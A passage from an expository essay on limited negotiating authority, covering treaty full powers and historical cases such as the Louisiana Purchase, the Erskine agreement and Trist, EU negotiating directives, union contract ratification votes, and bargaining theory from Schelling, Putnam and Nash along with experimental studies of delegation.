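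That is a hard test to meet. In *Cameroon v. Nigeria* (2002), Nigeria argued that a maritime boundary its head of state had signed in 1975 was invalid because the country's Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that heads of state need no full powers, so a limit on their authority is not manifest unless the state has properly publicized it. It added that governments have no general duty to follow constitutional developments in other countries. A foreign government, at least when it deals with a head of state, therefore has a lighter duty than an English bank did in 1856, which had to read a company's published deed before lending to it.

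Under Article 50, if the neighbor bribed the official, directly or through someone else, her country can invoke the bribe to invalidate its consent, even if 30,000 tons was within her instructions. The article does not cover a bribe from a fishing company acting on its own, because the corruption has to come from another negotiating state.

### How ratification changed full powers

In early modern Europe, lawyers treated a ruler's envoy much like a private agent. The ruler often promised in the full powers to ratify whatever the envoy agreed to within their limits. Ratification then confirmed that the envoy had been authorized, and a ruler who refused it was expected to show that the envoy had exceeded those powers. France gave this reason in 1630 when it refused to ratify a peace treaty its envoys had signed at Regensburg.

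This was risky for a ruler whose envoy was weeks away by horse, and full powers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries were often extremely specific. Governments later protected themselves better by reserving the right to decide after seeing the text. During the nineteenth century, states came to accept that a government could decline to ratify a treaty even if its envoy had followed every instruction. Constitutional limits also meant that some envoys could not honestly promise ratification. An American president, for example, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. For treaties that required ratification, full powers became permission to sign a text that the government would then consider.

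### Louisiana, 1803: more than the envoys had asked for

Early in 1803, the United States wanted control of the mouth of the Mississippi, which western farmers used to ship their crops. On March 2, Secretary of State James Madison instructed the two envoys to France to buy New Orleans and the Floridas, or as much of them as France would sell (*Letter from James Madison to Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*). His draft treaty left France everything west of the river and set the price at 30 million livres, or $5.5 million at the treaty's exchange rate, though the envoys could go higher.

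France offered all of Louisiana, including the enormous territory to the west. According to the Lehrman Institute, the two sides reached a deal less than three weeks after Monroe arrived in April. The envoys had no time to consult Washington. Their treaty, dated April 30, did not arrive there until July 14, and at that speed a question and its answer would have taken five months. France and Britain were close to war, and the offer might not have lasted. Livingston and Monroe agreed to a price of $15 million, including debts to American citizens that the United States assumed from France.

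In the Department of State's *To Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*, dated July 29, Madison told the two diplomats that President Jefferson entirely approved, although the western territory was "not embraced by your powers". He explained that when he wrote the instructions, nobody had expected France to sell so much, and asking for it might have made the United States look greedy. Livingston had suggested to the French that they give up some of the western land, but his letter reporting this arrived on April 5, a month after the instructions had left. Madison was less pleased with the money terms, which departed from his plan and put an unexpected strain on the Treasury.

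The Senate consented in October by 24 votes to 7. Because the treaty required ratification, the envoys had not bound the country by exceeding their instructions, and Jefferson could have turned the purchase down. It also matters why the instructions covered only land east of the river. Someone who tells an agent to buy the east bank may mean that the agent must not buy the west bank, or may never have imagined that it was for sale. According to Madison's letter, the second explanation applied to Louisiana.

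### The Erskine agreement, 1809: less than London had demanded

Six years later Madison was president and dealing with a British envoy. Britain was at war with France and seizing neutral ships under decrees called Orders in Council. Congress had cut off trade with both countries but allowed the president to reopen it with either one if it stopped interfering with American shipping.

On January 23, 1809, George Canning, the British foreign secretary, sent instructions to David Erskine, Britain's minister in Washington. Erskine could promise an end to the orders if the American government officially accepted three conditions:

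1. It would lift its restrictions on trade with Britain and keep those on France.
2. It would give up, for the rest of the war, any trade with enemy colonies that had been closed to it in peacetime.
3. It would let Britain capture American ships that tried to trade with France or with countries enforcing French decrees.

The instructions took 74 days to reach Erskine. He found he could get the first condition in substance, because Madison was willing to reopen trade with Britain alone. Robert Smith, the secretary of state, wanted to leave the second to a later treaty. Smith said the third would degrade the United States and was unnecessary, since Americans caught breaking their own country's law could not ask their government for help.

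Canning had permitted Erskine to show Smith the instructions in full, but Erskine thought this would be useless and did not. On April 18 and 19 he exchanged notes with Smith, promising that the orders would end on June 10, and Madison immediately proclaimed that trade would reopen on that date. Erskine then wrote to London that he had kept to the spirit of his instructions and, as far as he could, to the letter.

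Erskine's report arrived on May 22, and within two days the British government had disavowed the agreement. Canning replied that the three conditions had left Erskine no discretion. He could have acted before a formal treaty was ready, but only after the Americans had accepted all three.

News of the disavowal reached the United States in late July, after merchants had been shipping goods for three months. Madison restored the ban on August 9. According to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, Lord Liverpool promised that ships which had already sailed in reliance on the agreement would be exempt from the new order. The British government was therefore willing to protect traders who had trusted its envoy, though it would not keep his promise to their government.

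Madison thought it should have. Richardson reprints Madison's message to Congress of November 29 in *A Compilation of the Messages and Papers of the Presidents*. Madison accepted that a government might disavow its envoy if the agreement required ratification, if the envoy had given notice that he was departing from his instructions, or in extraordinary cases of unfairness. He argued that none of these applied and that the United States had already carried out its side. A speaker in Hansard's *Dispute with America* defended Erskine by arguing that he had obtained the conditions in the only form the American executive could give. This defense is fairly convincing for the first condition, but Smith had postponed the second and refused to recognize the third.

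The modern rules would not easily settle the dispute. If Erskine had authority to commit Britain, Article 47 would favor Madison, because nobody had told the Americans that Erskine could not accept less than the three conditions, though Smith had heard the conditions from him. But Madison had not asked to see Erskine's full powers, and under Article 7 a minister's office entitles him only to adopt a treaty's text. Britain could therefore have called the agreement an unauthorized act under Article 8. Madison would probably have replied that the circumstances showed an intention to do without full powers. Asking to see them would have taken him an afternoon, while waiting for London to confirm the agreement would have taken about three months.

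Because of the disavowal, Erskine lost his post and the two governments trusted each other less. His successor, Francis Jackson, implied that the Americans had known all along that Erskine was exceeding his instructions. Smith answered that his government had not known, and would never have made the agreement if it had. The American minister in London quoted this answer in his letter asking for Jackson's recall, which the Georgia Journal printed. Smith stopped dealing with Jackson in November. The United States declared war in June 1812, partly because of the orders, and Britain withdrew them five days later.

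### Nicholas Trist, 1848: acceptable terms from a man without authority

Nicholas Trist, the chief clerk of the State Department, went to Mexico in the spring of 1847 to negotiate an end to the Mexican-American War, which the United States was winning. His instructions required a border on the Rio Grande and the cession of New Mexico and Upper California, for no more than $20 million. He could pay more if Mexico also gave up Lower California or granted a right of passage across its southern isthmus.

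In October President James Polk recalled Trist, fearing that an envoy waiting in Mexico made the United States look too eager for peace. The letter took about six weeks to arrive. By then Mexico had a government willing to negotiate, and Trist believed it might fall if he left. He told the Mexicans about his recall, then decided to stay. On February 2, 1848, he signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo, which gave the United States the required border and territory. In return, the United States agreed to pay Mexico $15 million and to take on up to $3.25 million in American citizens' claims against Mexico.

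The price was within the cap in Trist's original instructions, but he no longer had authority to agree to any price. The Mexicans could not say they had been misled, and were taking a chance that Washington would accept the treaty anyway.

The treaty reached Washington on February 19. Polk was furious with Trist, and by then he would have liked more territory. But the treaty met terms that he had set, and he feared that Congress would refuse to pay for more fighting if he rejected it. He sent it to the Senate, which approved it with changes on March 10 by 38 votes to 14. Mexico accepted the changes in May.

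Polk dismissed Trist, and the government withheld his pay for the months after his recall. Congress did not compensate him until 1871. Polk was legally free to refuse the treaty, but Trist had made refusal much harder by showing that Mexico would sign on those terms. An agreement is harder to reject once the people who would bear the burden of the alternative know what terms are available.

### Negotiating directives in the European Union

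A modern negotiator can telephone the capital, but the answer may still take weeks if the principal is a group of governments. The European Union negotiates on behalf of 27 member states, and Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union divides the job into stages. For a trade agreement they run as follows:

1. The European Commission, the Union's executive, recommends opening talks.
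2. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, authorizes them and can issue *negotiating directives*, which serve as the Commission's instructions.
3. The Commission negotiates in consultation with a special committee that the Council appoints.
4. The Council decides whether to sign the text.
5. The European Parliament votes on whether to consent, and the Council then decides whether to conclude the agreement, the equivalent of ratifying it.

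A member state can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the Union's treaties. If the court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise those treaties.

In 2013 the Council authorized trade talks with the United States. Its directives excluded audiovisual services, such as film and television, from the negotiations on services, but allowed the Commission to ask for additional directives on any subject. The Council published the directives in October 2014, during the talks, so American negotiators could read instructions that governments had traditionally kept secret. Publication let the European public check what the Commission was seeking, but somewhat weakened the Commission's bargaining position.

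The Council and the Commission have also disagreed about how closely the directives can control the talks. For negotiations with Australia on linking their markets in carbon emission permits, the Council wanted to bind the Commission to detailed positions drawn up during the talks. The Court of Justice annulled the provisions that made those positions binding in 2015. It held that the Council could issue directives and require the Commission to consult the committee and keep it informed, but could not dictate the Commission's detailed positions. The Commission therefore keeps some discretion while it negotiates, but the Council can refuse to sign the resulting text.

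## Union negotiators and the members' vote

The European Commission negotiates for 27 governments, but a union may negotiate for thousands of employees, who cannot all attend the talks or be reached whenever a decision is needed. A *bargaining committee* negotiates for them, and in many unions the members then vote on the result, which is only a *tentative agreement* until the vote. Like a diplomat who signs *ad referendum*, the committee can settle the wording and leave the final decision to those it represents.

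Two federal agencies apply most of the American law on this subject. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) covers most private employers, and the Federal Labor Relations Authority covers most of the federal government.

### From demands to a vote

A union usually begins by asking its members what they want, and it may have to ask again if they reject a contract. After workers at the tractor maker John Deere rejected a contract in October 2021, their negotiators asked them about their concerns, according to Good Morning America.

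An administrative law judge at the Federal Labor Relations Authority (2007) left an unusually full record of what happens next. The case concerned about 7,000 technicians who maintain air traffic control equipment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their union, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists (PASS), negotiated with the FAA in these steps:

1. In December 2005, the two sides agreed on six bargaining sessions of two weeks each and acknowledged in writing that the union's members would vote on the result. An arbitrator then set July 21, 2006, as the last day for talks.
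2. Bargaining began on February 6. Whenever the chief negotiators agreed on an article, they initialed it and marked it as tentatively agreed.
3. On March 30, the union accepted all of the FAA's latest proposals. By April 4, the negotiators had initialed every article.
4. The union held nine briefings, from Baltimore to Honolulu, and mailed members the text, a comparison with the old contract and a ballot.
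5. On August 3, it announced that 98% of the roughly 2,000 members who voted had rejected the contract.

The judge also set out what each side owes the other along the way, relying mostly on NLRB decisions:

| Stage | Union | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative agreement | Must hold the vote within a reasonable time | Normally cannot withdraw before the vote |
| Members vote yes and the union tells the employer | Must sign | Must sign |
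| Members vote no | Must normally resume bargaining if the employer asks | Must normally resume bargaining if the union asks |

If the employer and the union made the members' vote a term of their bargain, the employer has more freedom to withdraw and can also insist on the agreed voting procedure.

A committee normally recommends a yes vote, but PASS campaigned for a no. It estimated that the FAA's terms would deny annual raises to 40% of the employees at first and to 80% by the end of the seven-year contract. PASS expected the FAA to impose those terms after July 21 without any vote, as it had done to another union in 2005, so the union accepted them in March to give its members the chance to vote them down.

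The FAA argued that a union cannot in good faith accept a contract and then campaign against it. The judge disagreed, because a union has to submit a tentative agreement to its members but does not have to support it. PASS had also told the FAA on March 30 that it would not support the agreement. The tactic was risky, since a yes vote would have obliged the union to sign a contract it thought was terrible.

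### Who may demand a vote

In *National Labor Relations Board v. New Britain Machine Co* (1954), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that union members may restrict their negotiators' authority by keeping the final decision for themselves, unless the union is bargaining in bad faith. The company argued that the union's negotiators had agreed to accept limited wage data. But it had known that the members would make the final decision, and they rejected the proposal the next day.

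Some employers wanted members to vote even when the union did not. William Simkin, who ran the federal agency that mediates labor disputes, recalls one reason in his speech *Refusals to Ratify Contracts* (Simkin, 1967). In the 1940s, many people believed that union members were more reasonable than their leaders and would accept offers the leaders had turned down.

The Darlington Veneer Company insisted that its first union contract take effect only if employees approved it by secret ballot. It also wanted the contract to lapse if fewer than half of them had union dues deducted from their pay. After three months of deadlock, the employees struck for a day, and the company refused to take 23 of them back. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Darlington Veneer Company, Inc* (1956), the Fourth Circuit upheld an order to reinstate them. It reasoned that the company was bargaining over the union's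 authority to represent the employees, which the law had already settled, rather than wages or working conditions.

The Supreme Court took the same view in *National Labor Relations Board v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp* (1958). The company had demanded a secret vote of all employees on its last offer before any strike. If they rejected the offer, the company would have 72 hours to make another and hold a second vote. The union struck, then gave in after about six weeks. By five votes to four, the Court held that an employer may propose such a clause but may not refuse to sign a contract without it, because the clause would let the employer deal with the employees rather than their union. Justice Harlan, dissenting on this point, could not understand a right to bargain that let a company propose something but not insist on it. His objection has some force, since a company may not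 know when firm argument becomes unlawful insistence.

An employer cannot insist that union members vote on a contract, even if the union has promised them a vote. In *Houchens Market of Elizabethtown Inc v. National Labor Relations Board* (1967), the union's negotiator had said during the talks that employees would have to approve any contract. After the union accepted the company's terms, the company refused to sign without that approval. The Sixth Circuit held that members decide how much authority to give their negotiators, and compared the company's demand to a union insisting on a vote by the company's stockholders.

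The principal therefore controls the limit. The union can require a vote or do without one, and it can restrict the vote to its members even though it represents everyone in the workplace unit. The employer can rely on the union's word that the members have approved. According to the judge in the PASS case, the NLRB accepted one such declaration although only one employee had attended the vote. It also held a union to a contract despite the union's objection that its members had not seen all the terms. The bank in *Turquand* had similar protection when it assumed that shareholders had passed a resolution.

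### A limit nobody mentioned

In January 1985, Thomas Wachter, a regional vice president of a union for Social Security employees, went away for other negotiations and appointed Thomas Biggar to act in his place. Wachter later testified that he had told Biggar not to sign any agreement without contacting a colleague, Jill Hastings. He did not tell the agency about this restriction.

Biggar and the agency's negotiator agreed on overtime rules around January 14. Two days later, Hastings called the agency to say there would be no such agreement. Biggar apologized for her call and said he intended to sign. On January 21 he asked for four more changes, and the agency made them. Wachter then ordered him not to sign, and Biggar resigned his post.

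In *National Council of SSA Field Operations Locals* (1986), the Federal Labor Relations Authority ordered the union to sign. Wachter's appointment had given Biggar apparent authority, and the union could not prove that the agency knew of the restriction. Biggar said he had mentioned it once, but the judge who heard the case did not believe him. A state that keeps its negotiator's instructions private runs the same risk under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention.

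The decision seems a little generous to the agency. Hastings had called before the two men settled the final text, and a call to Wachter would have cleared up the doubt. The judge gave her warning no weight because she ranked below the position Biggar was filling.

### Negotiators who cannot commit anyone

A limit on a negotiator's authority can be unacceptable even when it is announced. In February 1985, managers from the Brooklyn office of the Internal Revenue Service met a union to discuss moving a group of employees. The managers said at the start that only the district director could approve an agreement. The two sides settled every issue that afternoon, but the director then refused to sign.

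In *IRS and IRS Brooklyn District and NTEU and NTEU Chapter 53* (1986), the union claimed that the IRS managers had left the room and returned with full authority to make an agreement. The IRS denied this, and the judge believed its witnesses. The Federal Labor Relations Authority therefore found that there was no final agreement to enforce. But the same testimony showed that the IRS had broken its duty to send representatives who could make one. The union had gone along with the meeting but had not clearly given up its right to deal with such representatives, so the Authority ordered the IRS to resume the talks and send someone who could make an agreement.

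A union can reserve a decision for its members while a manager cannot reserve one for his boss, which may look unfair. The practical difference is that the district director could have attended the meeting or delegated the decision, whereas the office's 1,200 or so employees could hardly have done either without a vote. Employers can sometimes reserve approval too. In a case described in the PASS decision, a private day-care company's contract needed approval from its board of directors. The NLRB held that the company's president had to submit the contract promptly, though she was free not to recommend it.

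### Four votes

In September 2025, 52.89% of the railway signalmen who voted rejected a contract with raises of 18.8% over five years. Nine other unions had already ratified agreements with the railroads, according to Trains' *Signal workers' union rejects tentative contract agreement* (2025). The signalmen had also rejected their previous national agreement in 2022, with 60.57% voting no, according to FreightWaves' *Another rail union rejects tentative labor agreement*.

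Boeing workers in St. Louis voted 51% to 49% in October 2025 to reject an offer from the company and continue a strike that had lasted 84 days. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Defense Workers Reject Latest Offer, Extending Strike* (2025) describes it as the company's fourth offer, so the workers may not have been overruling their own negotiators.

In May 2026, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET) announced that over 65% of voting locomotive engineers at the CPKC railway had voted no, with a turnout of 71%. BLET (2026) linked the result to members' concerns about a proposed hourly wage structure.

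A majority against a contract does not always defeat it. In 2018, 54% of the Teamsters members who voted on a national contract with the delivery company UPS rejected it, but the union declared it ratified. Fortune's *Teamsters Union Approves UPS Labor Contract* (2018) explains that the union's constitution required a two-thirds majority to reject a contract if fewer than half of the members voted. Only 44% of the 209,000 members voted, so about 50,000 votes were cast against the contract, and rejection required about 61,000. If about 12,500 more members had voted and split the same way, rejection would have required only a simple majority, and the contract would have failed. Members also rejected six of the 36 local supplements, and the full package could not take effect until the union and UPS had renegotiated those.

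### How often members say no, and why

News reports are more likely to cover rejections than approvals, so they are a poor guide to how common rejections are. Simkin's agency found that, among negotiations in which a federal mediator sat at the table, the share with at least one rejection rose from 8.7% in fiscal year 1964 to 14.2% in 1967. These were the most difficult negotiations. Mediators followed another 12,000 to 14,000 cases a year from a distance, and if none of those had involved a rejection, the 1967 rate across both groups would have been about 5%.

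Simkin also asked the mediators why members had voted no. Wages were a major issue in 84% of the rejections. Members were comparing their contract with agreements reached elsewhere in about 28%, and politics within the union played a part in about 20%. Leaders had misread the members' feelings in 19% of cases and had promised too much in 11%.

Changing how the union ran the vote would probably not have helped much. The mediators thought about two-thirds of the agreements would have failed under any procedure and only 12% failed mainly because of the procedure. But the mediators had rarely attended the members' meetings, and Simkin (1967) acknowledged that some mediators might have been looking for a scapegoat after their own settlement failed.

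### Whether voting no pays

In about half of Simkin's cases, the members eventually accepted the same contract, a rearranged one that cost the employer no more, or one that added less than a cent per hour for each year of the contract. In the rest, they gained more than that. Most rejections did not involve a strike, so the members usually gave up little besides time for any improvement.

Strikes made rejection more expensive. Where the members gained little or nothing, the rejection added an average of 19 days to the strike. A worker earning $2.50 an hour who missed 13 working days would lose $260. An extra raise of one cent an hour in each year of a three-year contract would recover about $120 of that. The worker would need slightly more than two cents a year to break even by the end of the contract, though the higher wage would probably carry over into the next one.

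After Deere's workers rejected their first contract in 2021, the company raised the ratification bonus it offered from $3,500 to $8,500. They rejected the second contract too, but then ended a five-week strike by accepting a similar package, according to McGraw Hill's *The Threat of a Freight Railroad Strike Is Back* (2022).

Repeated votes are fairly common once members have rejected a deal. About a fifth of Simkin's cases involved two or more rejections. BNN Bloomberg's *Bombardier workers reject second tentative deal, setting stage for ‘pressure tactics’* (2026) reports that workers at the jet maker in Quebec turned down a second tentative deal in December 2026. Delay can also end the union's chance to bargain. PASS announced the result of its vote about two weeks after the deadline for talks, when the FAA may no longer have had to negotiate.

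Fear that members will reject an agreement can make bargaining less honest. Simkin's mediators saw employers hold back money for a second round and union leaders hesitate to agree to anything. In a few cases, the two sides secretly designed a first agreement to fail so that they could get the rejection out of the way.

Employers may also lose confidence in a union's negotiators. When 5,500 school support workers in Nova Scotia rejected a deal in November 2026, the province's labor relations minister said they had "overruled" their leaders. Danny Cavanagh replied in Labour Views Nova Scotia's *Tentative Means Tentative, Minister* (2026) that the members are the union. He is right that the members hold the authority, but an employer can still fairly complain if the negotiators misjudged what their members would accept, because it may have made its best concessions to get a deal that failed.

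Some unions avoid these problems by letting a council of representatives approve contracts. Simkin doubted this would help much, because dissatisfied members would elect new leaders and tell them to be tougher. He also thought employees who had approved a contract themselves were easier to manage while it lasted. His case for keeping the vote is fairly strong, since even in 1967 about 86% of the difficult negotiations he studied ended without a rejection.

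## Limited authority as a bargaining advantage

Principals usually limit an agent's authority to guard against mistakes and disloyalty, but a limit can also get them a better deal. A union negotiator who can say that the members would vote an offer down may get a better offer than one who could accept on the spot. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956).

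### A buyer who cannot pay more

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. He can announce that he will never pay more, but the seller has little reason to believe him, since he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. Now suppose he is buying for a company whose directors have authorized him to pay $16,000 "but not a cent more". If the directors cannot meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this, she has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. Schelling concludes that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", so a principal can gain by denying the agent that freedom.

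The limit has to be real. If the agent could pay $17,000 and explain himself to the directors afterwards, the seller would hold out for $17,000.

The seller also has to know about the limit before she commits to a minimum price. If she has already bound herself to take no less than $19,000, no price satisfies both limits. The same can happen when two people bargain by letter and each signs a final demand before receiving the other's.

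Finally, the limit has to be hard to undo. A buyer with no directors might bet someone $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house. But the seller could offer the other bettor a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that she will otherwise sell for $16,000 and the bettor will win nothing. A cap that the directors could raise by telephone has a similar weakness. If an agent can easily get its cap raised, it is less likely to miss a good opportunity, but the cap is also less useful in bargaining.

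A limit can be worth showing to the other side when it is stricter than what the side setting it would actually accept. The directors, for example, set their cap $4,000 below what the house was worth to them. The fisheries official's government had good reason to keep its 40,000-ton minimum secret, because that was the least it would accept. But it could have told her to accept no less than 50,000 tons and shown the neighbor that instruction.

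A limit on authority can also protect the agent. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, which gives a thief less reason to threaten the driver. He also mentions a Yale rule that instructors could not change a course grade once it was on record, which gave students less reason to pester instructors.

### What a cap does to the price

A *reservation value* is the worst deal a party would still accept. Suppose a seller will take 60 or more for a machine that is worth 100 to the buyer. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale, so their reservation values alone do not determine the price.

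The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. He wanted a rule that would leave no joint gain unclaimed, treat parties in identical positions alike, and give the same answer whatever units each party used to measure gains. He also required that removing an option the rule would not have chosen should make no difference. Only one rule meets all these conditions, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. At a price p, the product is

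(p − 60)(100 − p).

This is largest at p = 80, where each party gains 20.

Now suppose the buyer sends an agent who cannot pay more than 75, and the seller knows this. The product of their gains rises as the price goes from 60 to 80, so under the cap it is highest at 75. The buyer gains 25 instead of 20, and the seller gains 15. But suppose the seller has another offer and will not go below 80. Without the cap, they would agree on 90 and gain 10 each, so the cap loses them a deal worth 20 in total.

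A buyer often has to set the cap before learning the seller's minimum. If q is the probability that the minimum is 80 rather than 60, the buyer's expected gain is 25(1 − q) with the cap and 20(1 − q) + 10q without it. The cap helps the buyer only if q is below ⅓. At q = ¼, it raises the buyer's expected gain from 17.5 to 18.75 but reduces the seller's from 17.5 to 11.25, so the buyer gains much less than the seller loses.

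These figures depend on Nash's rule. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier (2000), in *Domestic and International Asymmetries in United States–European Union Trade Negotiations*, use a simpler assumption, that the parties settle near the midpoint of the range both would accept. With a cap of 75, the midpoint is 67.5. A cap of 85 would also lower the midpoint, to 72.5, but the price under Nash's rule would stay at 80 because the agent could still agree to it. Under the midpoint assumption, the capped agent is equivalent to a buyer to whom the machine is worth only 75, while the calculation under Nash's rule still includes the machine's full value to the company. A seller who knows that value will probably hold out for more than the midpoint.

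### Agreements the home side would ratify

The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, extended Schelling's argument to negotiators who need approval at home. In what he calls a *two-level game*, they bargain both with a foreign counterpart and with legislators, officials and interest groups at home. Each side's *win-set* is the set of all agreements that its home side would ratify in a yes-or-no vote. The negotiators can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

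A negotiator with a small win-set can press for better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if the win-set is too small, it no longer overlaps with the other side's, just as the buyer's cap of 75 ruled out a deal with a seller who needed 80.

The size of the win-set depends partly on what the home side would lose without a deal. Workers in two-income families can better afford a strike than sole breadwinners, so they are likely to reject more contracts. The voting rule also matters, since fewer treaties can win two-thirds of a legislature than a simple majority. Negotiators can change the win-set too. The Carter administration enlarged its own by offering public works projects and other inducements to wavering senators. A union leader who holds a strike vote to look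 tough may shrink the win-set and then have trouble persuading the members to accept a compromise.

Disagreement at home can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose 45% of voters would accept only treaty A, 45% only treaty B, and 10% either. Each treaty would win with 55%. If 90% would accept only A instead, B would fail. A divided government that commits its negotiator to A in advance may therefore rule out a treaty that both countries would have ratified.

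Putnam distinguishes *voluntary defection*, in which a government breaks a promise it could have kept, from *involuntary defection*, in which the negotiator cannot get the agreement ratified. The other side may struggle to tell which has happened, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

If the other side doubts that a deal will be ratified, it will ask for more in return. A negotiator therefore wants to persuade the other side that the proposed deal will pass but a slightly more generous one would fail. President Carter did this before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where the Germans wanted him to end controls on American oil prices. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and then discussed his political problems privately with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. He convinced Schmidt that he could not end the controls immediately but could do so by 1981.

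### Models and trade talks

Formal models differ on how often limited authority helps. In Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff's 1996 model, it helps only under quite limited conditions, which Clark and colleagues attribute to which party the model treats as uncertain. In that model, a government does not know exactly what its own legislature will accept, which can explain why some signed agreements fail. In an earlier model by Clark and Duchesne, the foreign negotiator lacks this knowledge, so the government can exaggerate how strict its legislature is and gains an advantage more often.

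Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, criticizes a related model by Milner and Rosendorff (1997). The model combines Nash's rule with *linear utility*, meaning that a country's loss grows in proportion to the distance between the deal and its preferred outcome. Butler argues that this combination rules out compromises we should expect to see.

An example shows why the criticism matters. Suppose country A wants to cut tariffs by 10 points, country B wants to cut them by 30, and tariffs stay unchanged without a deal. If each country's loss grows in proportion to the distance from its preferred cut, Nash's rule gives a cut of exactly 10 points, as A wants. Both countries gain equally from that cut, and any further cut takes from A exactly what it gives to B. If A's legislature would accept cuts of up to 12 points, its veto makes no difference. But if losses grow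 with the square of the distance, Nash's rule gives a cut of about 12.7 points. The veto then limits the cut to 12, which A's negotiator prefers to 12.7. Whether limited authority helps A therefore depends on the shape of A's preferences, which an outsider can hardly measure.

The farm talks between the United States and the European Community (now the EU) from 1986 to 1993 offer a practical test, because the two economies were similar in size and the Europeans changed their approval rules along the way. Clark and colleagues describe three stages:

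- At first, the European Commission could offer only what the most reluctant member states, led by France, would accept. The Americans wanted to end all farm subsidies by 2000. Attempts to conclude the talks failed in December 1990 and December 1991.
- In May 1992, the member states reformed their farm policy and gave the Commission more freedom. That November, it reached the Blair House agreement with the Americans, which would have cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21% over six years.
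- France denounced the agreement. In September 1993, the member states tightened their control over the Commission and asked for "clarification" of the terms. The Americans agreed to weaken the deal in Europe's favor, and the talks ended in December.

This sequence fits Schelling's argument well. Tight limits produced a deadlock, looser ones produced a deal, and tighter ones then improved the deal for Europe. But a French election and farmers' protests also raised the pressure on the Americans, who had their own limit. Congress's promise of a simple yes-or-no vote on the agreement was due to expire on December 15, 1993. A time limit can weaken a negotiator if the other side knows about it, because the other side can wait.

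Clark and colleagues also report a statistical study of American complaints about unfair trade between 1975 and 1993. The United States had less success against governments that faced more vetoes at home. The EU had many potential vetoes, but it was also the only main target that could withstand a trade war about as well as the United States, so its success may have had more to do with its economy than with those vetoes.

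These studies do not show that leaders should deliberately limit their own freedom to make concessions. Peter Evans reviewed the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a book that tested Putnam's ideas, and found that leaders seldom tried this and usually failed when they did. One likely reason is that a leader who stirs up domestic opposition to concessions cannot easily calm it when it is time to settle.

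### Experiments with commitments and agents

In the laboratory, researchers can make a limit real, visible and impossible to undo. For *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), Chlaß and Miettinen recruited 288 students in Germany to divide €12 in pairs, with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. In the basic game, a proposer offered a division while a responder secretly set the least she would accept. If the offer was below that minimum, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing.

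In another version, the responder announced a binding minimum before the proposer made an offer. She could in theory demand €10, because the proposer would then get €2 with or without a deal. In a third version, both players could commit at the same time.

Where responders could commit, they demanded about €6.40 on average, and none demanded €10. These demands were higher than the minimums they set secretly in the basic game, so they used the power to commit, but mostly to secure an equal split. By the late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal in both versions with commitments, while a significant number of pairs in the basic game still failed to reach one. The visible minimums probably helped because proposers no longer had to guess what the responder would accept.

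These students bargained for themselves. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used a similar game in which a delegate could take a player's place. Proposers with a delegate got a larger share, although the delegate did not commit them to anything. One possible reason is that responders were reluctant to punish a delegate for a low offer. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, report that 73% of proposers used a delegate when they had the choice. Responders did worse with a delegate if the proposer could not observe the delegation, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer.

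Some of the advantage that negotiators attribute to limited authority may therefore come from having someone else deliver the offer. But Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that using agents wasted substantially more of the possible gains than direct bargaining between principals.

A principal can combine a limit with a reward. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyzes a seller who gives her agent a minimum price and pays a commission on anything above it. She can gain substantially from this arrangement, but the minimum may prevent a sale she would have wanted.

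### Real and pretended limits

An agent who says "I'd have to ask my boss" may already have the authority needed. The other side may find this claim hard to check because, as Clark and colleagues argue, a negotiator can learn more about the person across the table than about someone who is not there.

The advantage of a pretended limit over a real one is that the agent can drop it. If the machine's seller needs at least 80, an agent who only pretended to have a cap of 75 can leave the room, come back with "approval" and agree on 90. An agent with a real cap loses the deal. But a seller who suspects the trick has good reason to hold out, and one who has seen a cap disappear is unlikely to believe the next one. Pretending is therefore riskier for a buyer who deals with the same suppliers every month than for a tourist in a market.

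Sutan and Vranceanu tested a related lie. Proposers dividing 200 points could let a delegate choose the offer, or choose it themselves and falsely say that a delegate had. When delegates could not refuse to take part in the lie, 43% of proposers lied. Responders accepted a poor offer of 30 points 72% of the time, whether or not the delegate had really chosen it.

Lying earned proposers an average of about 115 points, barely more than the 114 they earned by openly offering 80 points themselves. It might have earned them even less in a continuing relationship, since responders in the experiment could not check the claim and partners changed each round. The proposers lied about who had chosen the offer, and a lie about being unable to pay more may be harder to sustain, because the other side can test it by refusing to concede.

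### How the other side can respond

As a precaution, a negotiator can ask for proof of the other side's authority before talks start, including who has to approve a deal and how quickly they can answer. Putnam notes that a government may insist that its counterpart first secure negotiating room at home. Such proof is better evidence of an agent's authority than of its limits. A signed authorization to pay 75 shows that the company will honor a price of 75, but its directors might authorize 85 later that day.

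A party can also withhold its final concession until someone with authority agrees. Suppose the machine's seller comes down to 75 to meet the agent's cap, and the agent then reports that the directors will approve only 70. The seller has revealed that she would take 75 and has received nothing in return. She could instead stop at 80 and drop to 75 only in exchange for a binding signature. The employers who held money back in case union members rejected a first contract protected themselves in the same way, though a less generous first offer also makes rejection more likely.

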